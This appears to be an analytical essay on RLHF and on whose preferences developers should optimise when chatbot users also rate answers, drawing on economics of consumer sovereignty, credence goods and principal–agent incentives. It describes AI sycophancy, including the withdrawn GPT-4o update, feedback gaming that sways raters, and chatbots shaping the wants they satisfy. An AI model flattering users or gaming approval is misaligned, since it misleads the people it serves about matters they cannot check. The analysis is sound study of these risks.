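# Whose Preferences an AI Developer Should Optimise When Users Are Both Raters and Consumers

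## How the same people came to rate and consume an AI's answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce answers that human raters score highly. AI companies paid the first raters. Once chatbots had millions of users, companies began to collect ratings from them as well, through thumbs-up buttons, side-by-side choices and records of who came back. People who read an answer may therefore also help determine what the next version of the model writes, for themselves and everyone else.

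Developers need raters because much of what people ask a chatbot has no single correct answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better. A program can check a sum, but it has no correct answer to compare a poem with. Pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, does not remove the need for raters. It teaches the model to predict the next word in a vast collection of documents, and a model that predicts web pages well does not reliably do what a user asks.

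### The training pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The sequence of training steps it describes became the usual one.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage, supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts and produced a starting model.
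2. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.
3. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, on those pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, a prediction of how well the raters would like that answer.
4. The starting model then wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more probable.

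In the fourth step, the reward model scores the answers in place of the raters, and no human reads them. This is how the judgements of about 40 contractors could shape a model's answers to prompts that none of them had seen.

To get from pairs to scores, a developer has to assume something about how ratings arise. The common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

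P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two answers to the same prompt, r(a) and r(b) are their scores, and P is the probability that a rater picks a. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being picked, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

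The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself, and comparing two bad answers produces a winner just as comparing two good ones does. The formula also uses a single r for all raters. If half of them love jokes and half hate them, the reward model gives an answer with jokes a 50% chance of being preferred to a similar answer without them, the same as if no rater cared either way.

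The reinforcement learning step usually pursues this objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in full:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the set of probabilities that the model in training gives to each possible answer, and π₀ is the same for the starting model. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the answers that π generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when they are identical. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how strongly the expression penalises this movement. The reward model has learned only from answers like the starting model's, so the penalty discourages the new model from moving to answers where the scores are unreliable. It also keeps the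 new model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

The exact solution to this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, that answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 55 times as likely when β = 0.25. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model, depending on the value of β, which the raters don't choose.

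Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to avoid training a separate reward model. They rewrote the score in terms of how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the starting model's, substituted that into the Bradley–Terry formula, and trained the language model directly on the rated pairs. Their method, direct preference optimisation, does not change whose ratings count, because training fits the language model to the raters' choices with or without a separate reward model.

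### From hired raters to users

A paid annotator rates outputs for a developer under written guidelines and has no use for the answers. OpenAI hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that covered how well they spotted harmful text. Researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The contractors had to infer what the user who wrote each prompt had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors could guess wrong because they were not those users.

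Such labour is expensive. Lambert estimates in *Preference Data*, another chapter of his book, that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries, and he expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. But a developer can change the criteria hired raters use by editing their instructions, which it cannot do with users who tap a button for their own reasons. OpenAI, for example, told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they rated answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models.

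OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 and encouraged users to report problematic answers through the interface. Until the end of that year, a report could win $500 in credits for OpenAI's paid services through the *ChatGPT Feedback Contest*. OpenAI was mainly looking for faults and risks it did not know about. Still, *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of feedback features in chatbot interfaces, identifies ChatGPT's release as the point when public participation in developing language models widened.

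Some developers have since argued for going further. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, object that annotators who follow guidelines supply preferences that researchers have defined, while the people who use a chatbot have goals and values of their own. They propose to train on signals from users directly. The signals available, and what it takes to get them, differ a good deal:

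- Thumbs up or down. The user taps once and the company pays no wage. It also gets no reason for the verdict and no second answer to compare.
- Side-by-side choices. The product shows two answers and the user picks one, which gives the developer exactly the kind of pair that the Bradley–Terry formula needs. The company must generate an extra answer each time and interrupt the user to ask.
- Emoji reactions. On Meta's assistant a user can press and hold an answer to add a heart, and about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one. Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples in which a tenth had a heart. If every heart appeared only once, a set like that would take roughly 100 million messages to fill, so the method suits companies that already have an enormous audience.
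- Written comments. These can explain what went wrong, but somebody has to read and sort them.
- Behaviour during the conversation. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chatbots, recorded whether a user replied within ten minutes. A 2023 post from a newsletter on AI, Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, suggested regenerate clicks, long pauses and closing the tab in mid-answer. The company's logs can capture all of this without asking anybody anything. The difficulty is interpretation, since people also keep talking to a chatbot that has misunderstood them.
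- Return visits. The company has to wait a day or several weeks, and then cannot easily tell which answer brought the user back. Han and colleagues warn that signals as slow as this are much harder to model.

According to the Interconnects post, users' behaviour would probably show their revealed preferences, meaning what they actually choose, while their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably reflect what they think they should be grading. The two can conflict, so a developer that trains on "user feedback" has to decide which kind it means.

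Most of these signals concern one answer at a time, so they don't provide the pairs that Bradley–Terry needs. The developer instead trains a model to predict the probability of the signal, given the conversation and the answer. Han and colleagues call theirs P[Love], the probability of a heart. That probability then serves as a reward in reinforcement learning.

When users rate replies in their own chats, the rater is always the person who wrote the prompt. Hired raters had made it possible to separate the two roles. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with raising the question, still open, of whether the same person should do both. Separating them is a way to avoid sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant.

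### Where user feedback enters

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post from May of that year, explains how the company was then training and reviewing new versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an April update to its model GPT-4o that had made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. After supervised fine-tuning, the company runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. They cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, so in its simplest form the total reward is

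R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where each r is a score on one criterion and each w is the importance the developer gives it. OpenAI's post does not disclose its weights. Han and colleagues do disclose theirs: 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, both as hired annotators judge them, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts from users. (They apply each reward to its own set of prompts instead of adding the scores up for every answer, but the weights do the same job.) How much a user's approval should count is, at this stage, a number that somebody at the company types in.

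OpenAI then reviews the finished candidate. It runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. In "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to the model at length to look for problems that the test sets miss. A poor result on separate safety evaluations can block a launch. If the candidate still looks promising, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares how people respond to each version, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Staff weigh all these results when deciding whether to launch. In the same post, OpenAI committed to treating faults of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B test looks good.

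User approval is thus used twice, first as a reward in training and then as evidence in the decision to launch. If users' ratings are biased, the A/B test will tend to share that bias, leaving the offline tests and the staff to catch it. User approval matters at launch even where it plays only a small part in training. According to Nie and colleagues, trained annotators supply the main reward for Meta's social chatbots and user signals are auxiliary, but week-long A/B tests of how much people use the product are the main measure of an update's success.

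### Four roles

The word "user" tends to merge four roles. The rater supplies the feedback, the consumer reads the answer and acts on it, the payer funds the product, and a third party bears some of the consequences without taking part in the conversation. Ouyang and colleagues listed similar groups when they asked whom they were aligning their model to: the organisation that trains it, the customers who build products on it, the end users of those products, and the wider population. They noted that a customer might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which is not necessarily what those people want.

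| Setting | Rater | Consumer | Payer | Affected third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotation | Hired contractor | Users of the eventual product | Developer pays the rater; customers pay for the product | Anyone the answers concern |
| Free consumer chatbot | User | Same user | Investors, advertisers or other people's subscriptions | People the user advises, writes to or argues with |
| Workplace product | Employee, if the contract lets the developer use ratings | Same employee | Employer | Clients and colleagues |
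| Companion app | User, sometimes alongside hired annotators | Same user | Same user, or advertisers | Family and friends |

A user who rates answers and pays for a subscription to a companion app or general chatbot fills the first three roles at once. In a workplace, the employee may give a thumbs up to an answer that gets a report finished by five o'clock, while the employer is paying for an accurate report. In all four settings, affected third parties rate answers only if they happen to be users too.

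The developer chooses the weights and needs a reason for its choice. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that AI developers rarely state what role annotators' judgements are supposed to play, although decisions about whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their answers depend on it. The same is true of ratings from users, so a developer whose raters are also its consumers has to decide whose preferences to optimise.

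One answer is that the developer should optimise for users' own choices, following the principle of consumer sovereignty, that consumers' choices should determine what producers make. A second is users' considered interests, meaning what they would endorse on reflection if they knew the consequences. A third is the developer's own standards, which it writes down and trains raters to apply. A fourth is the preferences of the wider public, because people who never use the chatbot are also affected by what it tells those who do.

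## The case for letting users' choices decide

Consumer sovereignty, the simplest of the four answers, holds that the developer should make more of whatever users choose. Economists developed the idea between the 1930s and the 1970s, mostly in debates about socialism and advertising. Some of their reasons for it apply well to chatbots, but others depend on features of markets that chatbots lack.

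### Where the principle comes from

Historians usually credit the term "consumers' sovereignty" to William Harold Hutt, an English economist who taught in Cape Town. Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty* traces it from a manuscript Hutt circulated privately in 1931 to his book *Economists and the Public* (1936). The reviewer for *The Economic Journal* said he could not understand the phrase. Hutt called consumers sovereign when they keep the power to demand or refuse goods instead of handing it to political institutions.

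Hutt cared mainly about power. According to Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, he paid only passing attention to consumers' welfare or to efficiency. He did not claim that people always know what is good for them. He accepted that other people shape our tastes, and he thought the popular taste of his day appalling, but he put liberty and tolerance first and concluded that economists must put up with tastes they dislike. Later economists often defended the principle by arguing instead that consumers are the best judges of their own welfare. Evidence that people choose badly weakens that argument much more than it weakens Hutt's.

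Hutt and his colleagues at the London School of Economics liked to compare buying with voting. One of them, Lionel Robbins, described bidding in a market as "a continuous election with proportional representation". People with unusual tastes can still buy what they want in a market if enough of them will pay, whereas the losing side in an ordinary election gets a government it did not want.

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists infer a shopper's preferences from her purchases instead of speculating about her satisfaction. If she buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals that she prefers A. Her choices must be consistent, which means she must not buy B on another day when she could afford A. If they meet this condition, and a stronger version that covers chains of choices, an economist can reconstruct her ranking of the baskets without asking her.

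People's choices are often inconsistent, shifting with mood, wording or the order of the options. Robert Sugden, a British economist, argued in 2004 that consumer sovereignty can still be defended. In his view, people have an interest in being able to get what they want when they want it, even if they wanted something different yesterday. A market serves them well if it gives them wide opportunities, so nobody has to work out their "true" preferences first.

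### Turning the principle into a training rule

For a chatbot, the principle becomes a rule that the model should write an answer more often the more users choose it over the alternatives. The formulas in the previous section do this already if the ratings come from users. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, a and b, which start out equally likely, and that a share s of users prefers a. Combining the Bradley–Terry formula with the exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective gives

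π(a) / π(b) = (s / (1 − s))^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of users prefer response a to response b. At β = 1, the trained model writes response a 60% of the time and response b 40%, which looks like Robbins's proportional representation. The share for response a rises to 84% at β = 0.25 and 98% at β = 0.1.

Even a model that gives answers in proportion to users' preferences differs from a market. If 60% of a café's customers want tea and 40% want coffee, the café can sell everyone the right drink. If users are split the same way between two answers, a model that picks at random in those proportions satisfies only 52% of them (0.6² + 0.4²), because it does not match answers to people. A model that always gives the more popular answer satisfies 60% and never satisfies the rest. To do better, the developer has to let the answer depend on the user, by following their instructions, offering settings or using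 a record of their own choices.

### Why the principle might suit chatbots

The best-known argument for leaving decisions to individuals is the one Friedrich Hayek made in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (DiLorenzo, 2025). Hayek held that a central authority can gather general, scientific knowledge but not "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". He gave the example of a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. A tenant who asks a chatbot to shorten an email to her landlord has the same kind of knowledge. She knows the landlord, the history of their dispute and how much the deposit matters to her, none of which the developer knows.

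Hayek also thought that prices pass on such knowledge in condensed form. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, and hardly any of them need to know why. A rating can work in a similar way. When the tenant picks the blunter of two drafts, her choice reflects what she knows about her landlord, and she does not have to explain it to anyone.

But the same essay contains two reasons for caution. Hayek granted that well-chosen experts may hold the best scientific knowledge available. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine is the authority on her own symptoms, but not on the pharmacology. He also distrusted statistics, because they lump together things that differ in ways that matter to the person deciding. A reward model trained on millions of ratings is such a statistical summary. It can take account of what a user typed, but not of what she left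 out. Hayek wanted the "man on the spot" to decide, which is a better argument for giving each user control over her own answers than for training one model on everybody's approval. And unlike buying tin, giving a thumbs up costs no money, so it carries little information about how much the user cares.

Another argument for letting users decide is representation, the concern behind Han and colleagues' objection to annotators' guidelines. Users are at least the people the answers are for. Hutt believed that each person's preferences ought to have equal influence on what an economy produces, but he admitted that the rich could back theirs with more money. Ratings avoid this problem because a rich user's thumbs up counts for no more than a poor user's, although a user who rates often will count for more than one who never does.

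Abba Lerner, another economist from the same circle, objected to paternalism from personal experience. In a 1972 article he recalled asking a teacher for something and being told, "You do not want that". He wrote that he would have minded less if she had told him that he could not have it, or that it was wicked to want it. He was hurt because she denied that the want was his. Similarly, a chatbot that openly refuses a request does not deny that the user wants what they asked for. But if a novelist asks for a harsh review of her draft and the model quietly writes a gentle one, because its developer has decided that people don't really want harsh reviews, the developer is denying her preference as the teacher denied Lerner's.

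Some evidence supports Lerner. In 2005, the economist Joel Waldfogel found that people valued things they had bought for themselves up to 18% more, per dollar spent, than gifts from friends and family. Those givers knew the recipients and wished them well, whereas a developer may wish its users well but doesn't know them. In 2014, Jesse Cunha compared two programmes for poor Mexican villagers, one giving food and the other cash, and found no sign that people given cash spent it on less healthy things. Both results concern goods that people can judge fairly easily, such as jumpers and groceries, so they are less relevant to tax advice, which is harder to judge.

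Finally, users' choices change when their needs do. Hayek wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". A guideline reflects what its writers expected people to need when they wrote it. If an examination board changes its syllabus in September, pupils will start preferring different explanations that month, before anyone at the company hears of it. Prices can change within minutes, but new choices affect a model only after retraining, so the benefit depends on how often the developer retrains it. A user who wants something different today does better to say so in her prompt.

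### An experiment on choices and instructions

Users can exercise sovereignty over a model either by telling it what they want or by showing it what they choose. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods in an experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Each participant first made 13 choices between two lotteries, such as a certain prize and a chance of a larger one. They then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and they could look back at their own choices while they wrote.

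The researchers set up two agents for each person, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the person's 13 choices and the other their written instructions. Participants then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would score the agents against these choices. The researchers based each person's bonus on a random draw from that person's new choices and the choices the agents had made for them, so participants had a reason to choose honestly and to write useful instructions.

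| Information given to the agent | Share of new choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 past choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and instructions is statistically significant but small, less than half a question out of 13. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the person, choices added nine percentage points and instructions added six. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions when Ellis and Huang took them from the harder problems, but not when they took them from easy ones, where nearly everyone picks the same lottery.

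Instructions seem to have done worse than choices because most participants wrote them badly. When Claude wrote instructions from the same choices, the agent that followed them did about as well as the agent given the choices themselves, so words can evidently convey these preferences. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' averaged 239.

The averages hide large differences between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the rest tied. Choices had their biggest advantage among people whose decisions departed from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. Suppose that someone prefers a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one. The theory implies that she should also prefer a 25% chance of the smaller prize to a 20% chance of the larger one, because both probabilities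 have been cut to a quarter. Many people switch. Three-quarters of the participants showed at least one such switch, or the reverse of it. Each further switch lowered the accuracy of instructions by 4.1 points and that of choices by 2.6. (A person who switches can still have a stable ranking of lotteries, so this is not the inconsistency that troubles Samuelson's method.)

Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Ellis and Huang asked each participant to hand some decisions to one of the two agents. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, a rate the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

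For a developer deciding what to train on, the experiment's lesson is narrower than its headline result. It used each person's choices to serve that same person, so it supports personalisation but did not test pooling everyone's choices into one model. Participants saw each lottery's odds and average payout, and flattery could not sway their choices. The study also judged the agent against further choices people made. This is reasonable for lotteries, but it measures how well the agent imitates people and cannot detect when they choose badly. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when their choices and statements diverge, for example because they give too much weight to the present.

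### What the principle assumes

Choices are a good guide to what a developer should produce under four conditions:

- Users can judge the options. A user can tell whether a limerick amuses her. She may never find out that a chatbot misread her tenancy agreement, and in that case her thumbs up records only that the answer sounded right.
- The seller did not create the preference it now satisfies. Otherwise the seller is in effect choosing on the buyer's behalf.
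- The choice does little harm to anyone else. Lerner wrote this condition into the principle, which he limited to cases that involve no "extra sacrifice for anybody else". A user may be delighted with a well-written false accusation against a neighbour, and the neighbour has no button to press.
- Users have real alternatives. If both drafts on the screen flatter the user, picking one of them does not show that she wants flattery. Hutt expected a strong state to keep producers competing, because he did not believe that competition maintained itself.

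Hutt's defence can still hold if the first condition partly fails, since he never claimed that people choose wisely. It depends more on the second, because if companies decide what people want, then companies hold the power he assigned to consumers.

### Galbraith's objection and Hayek's reply

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), the Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that modern producers create the wants they satisfy. He imagined a man whom demons attack each morning and fill with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. Galbraith thought we should applaud the man's efforts to find these goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons". As Econlib, an online economics library, points out, Galbraith objected to counting it as an achievement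 when an industry satisfies a want it produced, not to silly or even immoral wants themselves.

Hayek replied in 1961, in an essay that DiLorenzo also reprints. He accepted Galbraith's starting point and went further, writing that people learn nearly all their wants from others, apart from food, shelter and sex. But a want is not unimportant just because it is learned. Nobody wanted Jane Austen's novels before she wrote them, but a taste for them is still worth having. Schools set out to create such tastes, and few people object.

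That answers the charge that wants which come from outside are worthless. Galbraith also made the more specific charge that the seller itself creates them, and Hayek's reply was factual. He argued that every producer tries to influence consumers but competes with all the others and with everything else that affects a person's tastes, so no single producer can "determine" what a particular consumer wants. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if one could. He added that even a consumer who heard from only one producer would soon learn from other people's example.

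Frederic Benham, who taught alongside Hayek in London, expressed the optimistic view in a 1938 textbook, writing that a monarch whom slaves advise and cajole "remains a monarch none the less" (quoted in Desmarais-Tremblay). The comparison is convincing when the monarch has many advisers.

A chatbot weakens both of Hayek's safeguards. An advertisement for orange squash reaches everyone in the same form and competes with other advertisements. A chatbot talks to one person, often for a long time, adjusts to what she has just told it, and is itself the product. Rival companies cannot take part in that conversation. Her friends cannot see it either, so she gets less of the correction that Hayek expected from other people's example. Ruan (2026) concludes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that AI systems could become very good at satisfying wants that they helped to create, which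 would make people's choices weaker evidence of their welfare. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

Hayek's reply to Galbraith still applies to much of what people do with chatbots. A tenant wants her deposit back before she opens the app, and a programmer wants the code to run. These wants come from outside the conversation, and the user can often check afterwards whether the answer met them. A chatbot may also introduce someone to Portuguese poetry, and Hayek would be right to call that a gain. Galbraith's objection is strongest when the want arises within the conversation and only the same product can satisfy it, such as the wish for another hour with a companion character or for that character's approval.

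The type of feedback a developer uses also matters. Rewarding a model when users put a heart on a reply encourages it to give them what they want at that moment, while rewarding it when they come back the next week encourages it to change what they want in the meantime, even if nobody at the company intended that.

### Answers, settings and products

Users can choose at three levels: between single answers, between settings that govern many answers, and between products.

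At the level of answers, the principle works well for matters of taste and for tasks whose results the user can check. But when a developer trains a model on a user's choice, that choice also affects other people. A user who picks the draft that takes her side in a quarrel gets the draft she wanted, but if the developer trains on her choice, people who would have preferred a neutral draft become more likely to get a partisan one. The developer has not asked them, and the user probably did not mean to choose for them.

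Settings let users choose how a chatbot behaves without changing it for anyone else. In August 2025 OpenAI began to offer ChatGPT users a menu of preset personalities, including Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Someone who finds the standard manner too warm can pick Robot. She chooses in advance, when she isn't reacting to a particular answer, and can change her mind later. But a setting can't help with things she is unable to judge, such as whether a drug dose is correct, and Cynic and Listener may both give her the same wrong dose.

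A user's choices at different levels can conflict. She might ask for blunt criticism in her settings and then give a thumbs up to every compliment. Consumer sovereignty contains no rule for ranking these choices, but developers end up ranking them anyway. Ellis and Huang gave an agent a participant's instructions and past choices in cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. The agent followed the instructions 67% of the time when running on Claude and 49% of the time when running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest that the two companies' training methods explain the difference, although they did not test this.

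The choice of product comes closest to what Hutt had in mind, because a customer who cancels stops paying the developer. It also lets people reject a developer's whole approach, including its decision to train on ratings. How easily they can switch depends on competition, and in a workplace the employer usually makes the choice. Even with plenty of rivals, choosing a product is a crude way to express a preference about any one feature. Someone who keeps paying because the chatbot writes good code also gets its flattery, and the company can't tell from her payments that she would rather do without it.

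## The producer-incentive argument: sellers supply what is rewarded

One economic objection to training on users' ratings is that consumer sovereignty works only if buyers can judge what they are choosing between, and sometimes they can't. A producer incentive is the reward a seller gets for one kind of output over another. When that reward depends on customers' approval, sellers put their effort into whatever wins approval. This leads to better quality when customers can recognise it, but when they can't, a confident manner or agreement with what the customer already thinks may win just as much approval at lower cost. This can happen without dishonesty. For example, a doctor who notices that patients leave happier with a prescription may drift into writing more of them.

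### What a customer can judge, and when

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970, and Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge well even after using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, because a shopper can inspect them before buying, and wine as an experience good, because she has to drink it first. Medical treatment and car repairs are standard credence goods. The patient or driver relies on the seller both to say what she needs and to supply it. The survey *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) points out that even after paying, she may still worry that the work was never done or that she didn't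 need it.

Chatbots supply all three:

| Type of good | When the user can judge it | Chatbot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Search | On reading the answer | A limerick, a politer version of an email, a choice of names for a cat |
| Experience | After using the answer | A recipe, a spreadsheet formula, a travel itinerary |
| Credence | Perhaps never | A reading of a tenancy agreement, a likely diagnosis, a summary of a report the user hasn't read |

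Many answers belong in more than one row. A programmer can see right away whether code is tidy and find out within minutes whether it runs, but she may never discover that it leaves her customers' passwords exposed.

The timing of the rating also matters. Users who tap thumbs up usually do so just after reading a response, before they have tried a recipe it contains, for example. They can then judge an experience good no better than a credence good, so their ratings mostly reflect what is on the screen. Return visits come later and can reflect whether the recipe worked. Neither signal will reflect a mistake about a tenancy agreement that never leads to a dispute.

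Many businesses pay for language models by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and can't easily check even how many tokens they have bought. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that providers have a significant economic incentive to exploit this, especially the growing number of small ones with less reputation to lose.

Repeat business is poor evidence of quality in credence goods markets. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experiment on generative AI in these markets, starts from a standard model of human experts. Half the customers have a minor problem, which costs the expert 2 to treat, and half have a serious one, which costs 6. If customers can't verify the treatment and the expert isn't liable for the result, the model predicts that self-interested experts will sell everyone the cheap treatment for 3. Customers still come, because a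 visit is worth 2 to them on average and staying away is worth 1.6. A firm that counted only visits would therefore think its business was healthy, even though half its customers left with their problem unsolved.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Customers often see only part of what a producer does. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled this problem using an employer and a worker with several tasks. They wanted to explain, among other things, why firms pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers would respond strongly to a bonus.

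In a hypothetical example of the model, a maths tutor divides her time between drilling pupils for next week's test and building the understanding they will need next year. The school can measure only test scores.

1. The tutor enjoys her work up to a point. For a fixed salary she will happily do four hours a week, and she doesn't mind how she divides them. If the school asks for half and half, it gets two hours of each.
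2. The school introduces a bonus for test scores. An hour of drilling now earns extra money and an hour on understanding earns none, although both are equally tiring.
3. She therefore moves all her time to drilling. The bonus also makes longer hours worthwhile, so she drills for six hours.
4. If pupils need both kinds of teaching, the school has made itself worse off. Suppose that the value of the lessons is the hours of drilling multiplied by the hours on understanding. It falls from 2 × 2 = 4 to 6 × 0 = 0, while the tutor works harder than before and test scores go up.

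She maximises b·d − ½(d + u − 4)², where d is hours of drilling, u is hours on understanding and b is the bonus per hour of drilling. With b = 0, any division of four hours suits her equally well. With b = 2, she spends six hours on drilling and none on understanding.

The model implies that an employer should weaken the reward for the task it can measure, sometimes to the point of paying a fixed wage, if the task it can't measure is important enough. The employer can also look for a way to measure the neglected task.

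With a chatbot trained on user approval, the measured task is to give answers that please users when they read them, and the unmeasured task is to be right where users can't check. These tasks compete because some answers can't do both, not because of fatigue, since a language model doesn't tire. For example, a reply can't tell a user that her business plan is sound and also that it will probably fail. Often the tasks don't conflict. A polite explanation of long division can be as accurate as a rude one, and in such cases the incentive model gives no reason to expect approval to crowd out accuracy.

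Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies have close counterparts in training. A developer can put less weight on user approval, or raise β, the penalty that keeps the trained model near its starting point. Either change is much like paying the tutor a fixed wage, which does not affect how the tutor divides the hours. The drawback is that the model learns less from approval. Adding separate rewards for correctness, as OpenAI does, corresponds to measuring the neglected task, and how well it works depends on how accurately correctness is measured.

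### Reporting the boss's opinion

The multitask model explains why a worker neglects what nobody measures. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why she may also misreport what she knows. When a firm relies on a supervisor's subjective judgement of her, she gains by agreeing with the supervisor.

*Why Yes Men*, a summary on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic case. A boss needs to estimate some number, and an employee can estimate it more accurately the harder she works. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own and wants to reward hard work, which he can't observe. If nobody will ever learn the true number, he can only compare her estimate with his own, so he pays her more the closer the two are. This encourages effort because both are estimating the same number, so a careful estimate will usually be closer to his than a careless one. But if the employee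 has some idea of what he thinks, she can also get closer by shading her report towards his estimate.

Suppose a worker estimates that a project will cost £100,000 and gathers from her boss's remarks that he expects about £140,000. Her estimates are typically off by £10,000 and his by £20,000, and her impression of his view is off by a further £22,000 or so. If she wants only to get the cost right, she should report £104,000, since his opinion contains a little information that hers lacks. If she wants to match his opinion, she should report £120,000. The incentive to agree with him therefore adds £16,000 to her report. If the boss stops paying her for agreement, he can get her honest opinion, and Prendergast shows that firms may do best to give up incentive pay for this reason. However, she then has less reason to investigate carefully.

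Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, find similar behaviour when employees compete for promotion, the supervisor's prior opinion is strong, and little information arrives afterwards.

Chatbot users often disclose their opinions and often don't check the answers they get. A user who writes "my landlord has to repaint every year, doesn't he?" has disclosed her opinion in the prompt, and if she never checks the law, she can compare the answer only with what she already believed. If she asks why her code crashes, she soon finds out whether the answer was right. If she asks about something she has no view on, the chatbot has no opinion of hers to agree with.

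Unlike a chatbot user, the boss in Prendergast's model chooses a payment scheme knowing how employees will respond to it, and he forms his opinion before he reads the report. The user only rates answers, and an answer can change her mind before she rates it. A good explanation can therefore earn approval for an unwelcome truth, which the yes-man model leaves out. A misleading explanation can also earn approval for a falsehood. This allows feedback gaming, which means earning good ratings by influencing the rater instead of by giving a better answer.

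### When customers grade teachers, doctors and freelancers

Universities have long asked students to rate their teachers, but good evidence on these ratings is scarce because students usually choose their own courses and professors. The United States Air Force Academy instead assigns students at random to sections of its compulsory courses, and all sections of a course share a syllabus and exams. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students to follow people from introductory calculus into the later mathematics and engineering courses that build on it. Each professor marked one calculus exam question for every student, so a lenient professor could not raise only his own students' grades.

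The researchers estimated how much each calculus professor raised students' results in calculus itself and in the later courses, then ranked the professors on both measures and on their student evaluations:

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Evaluations and results in the current course | 0.36 |
| Evaluations and results in later courses | −0.31 |
| Results in the current course and in later courses | −0.68 |

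A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and −1 would mean reversed ones. The professor who did least for students' later results ranked sixth in the evaluations. Students of senior and more experienced professors tended to do worse in calculus but better afterwards. Carrell and West could only speculate about why. One possibility is that less experienced professors kept closer to the material on the exam, which all the professors saw in advance.

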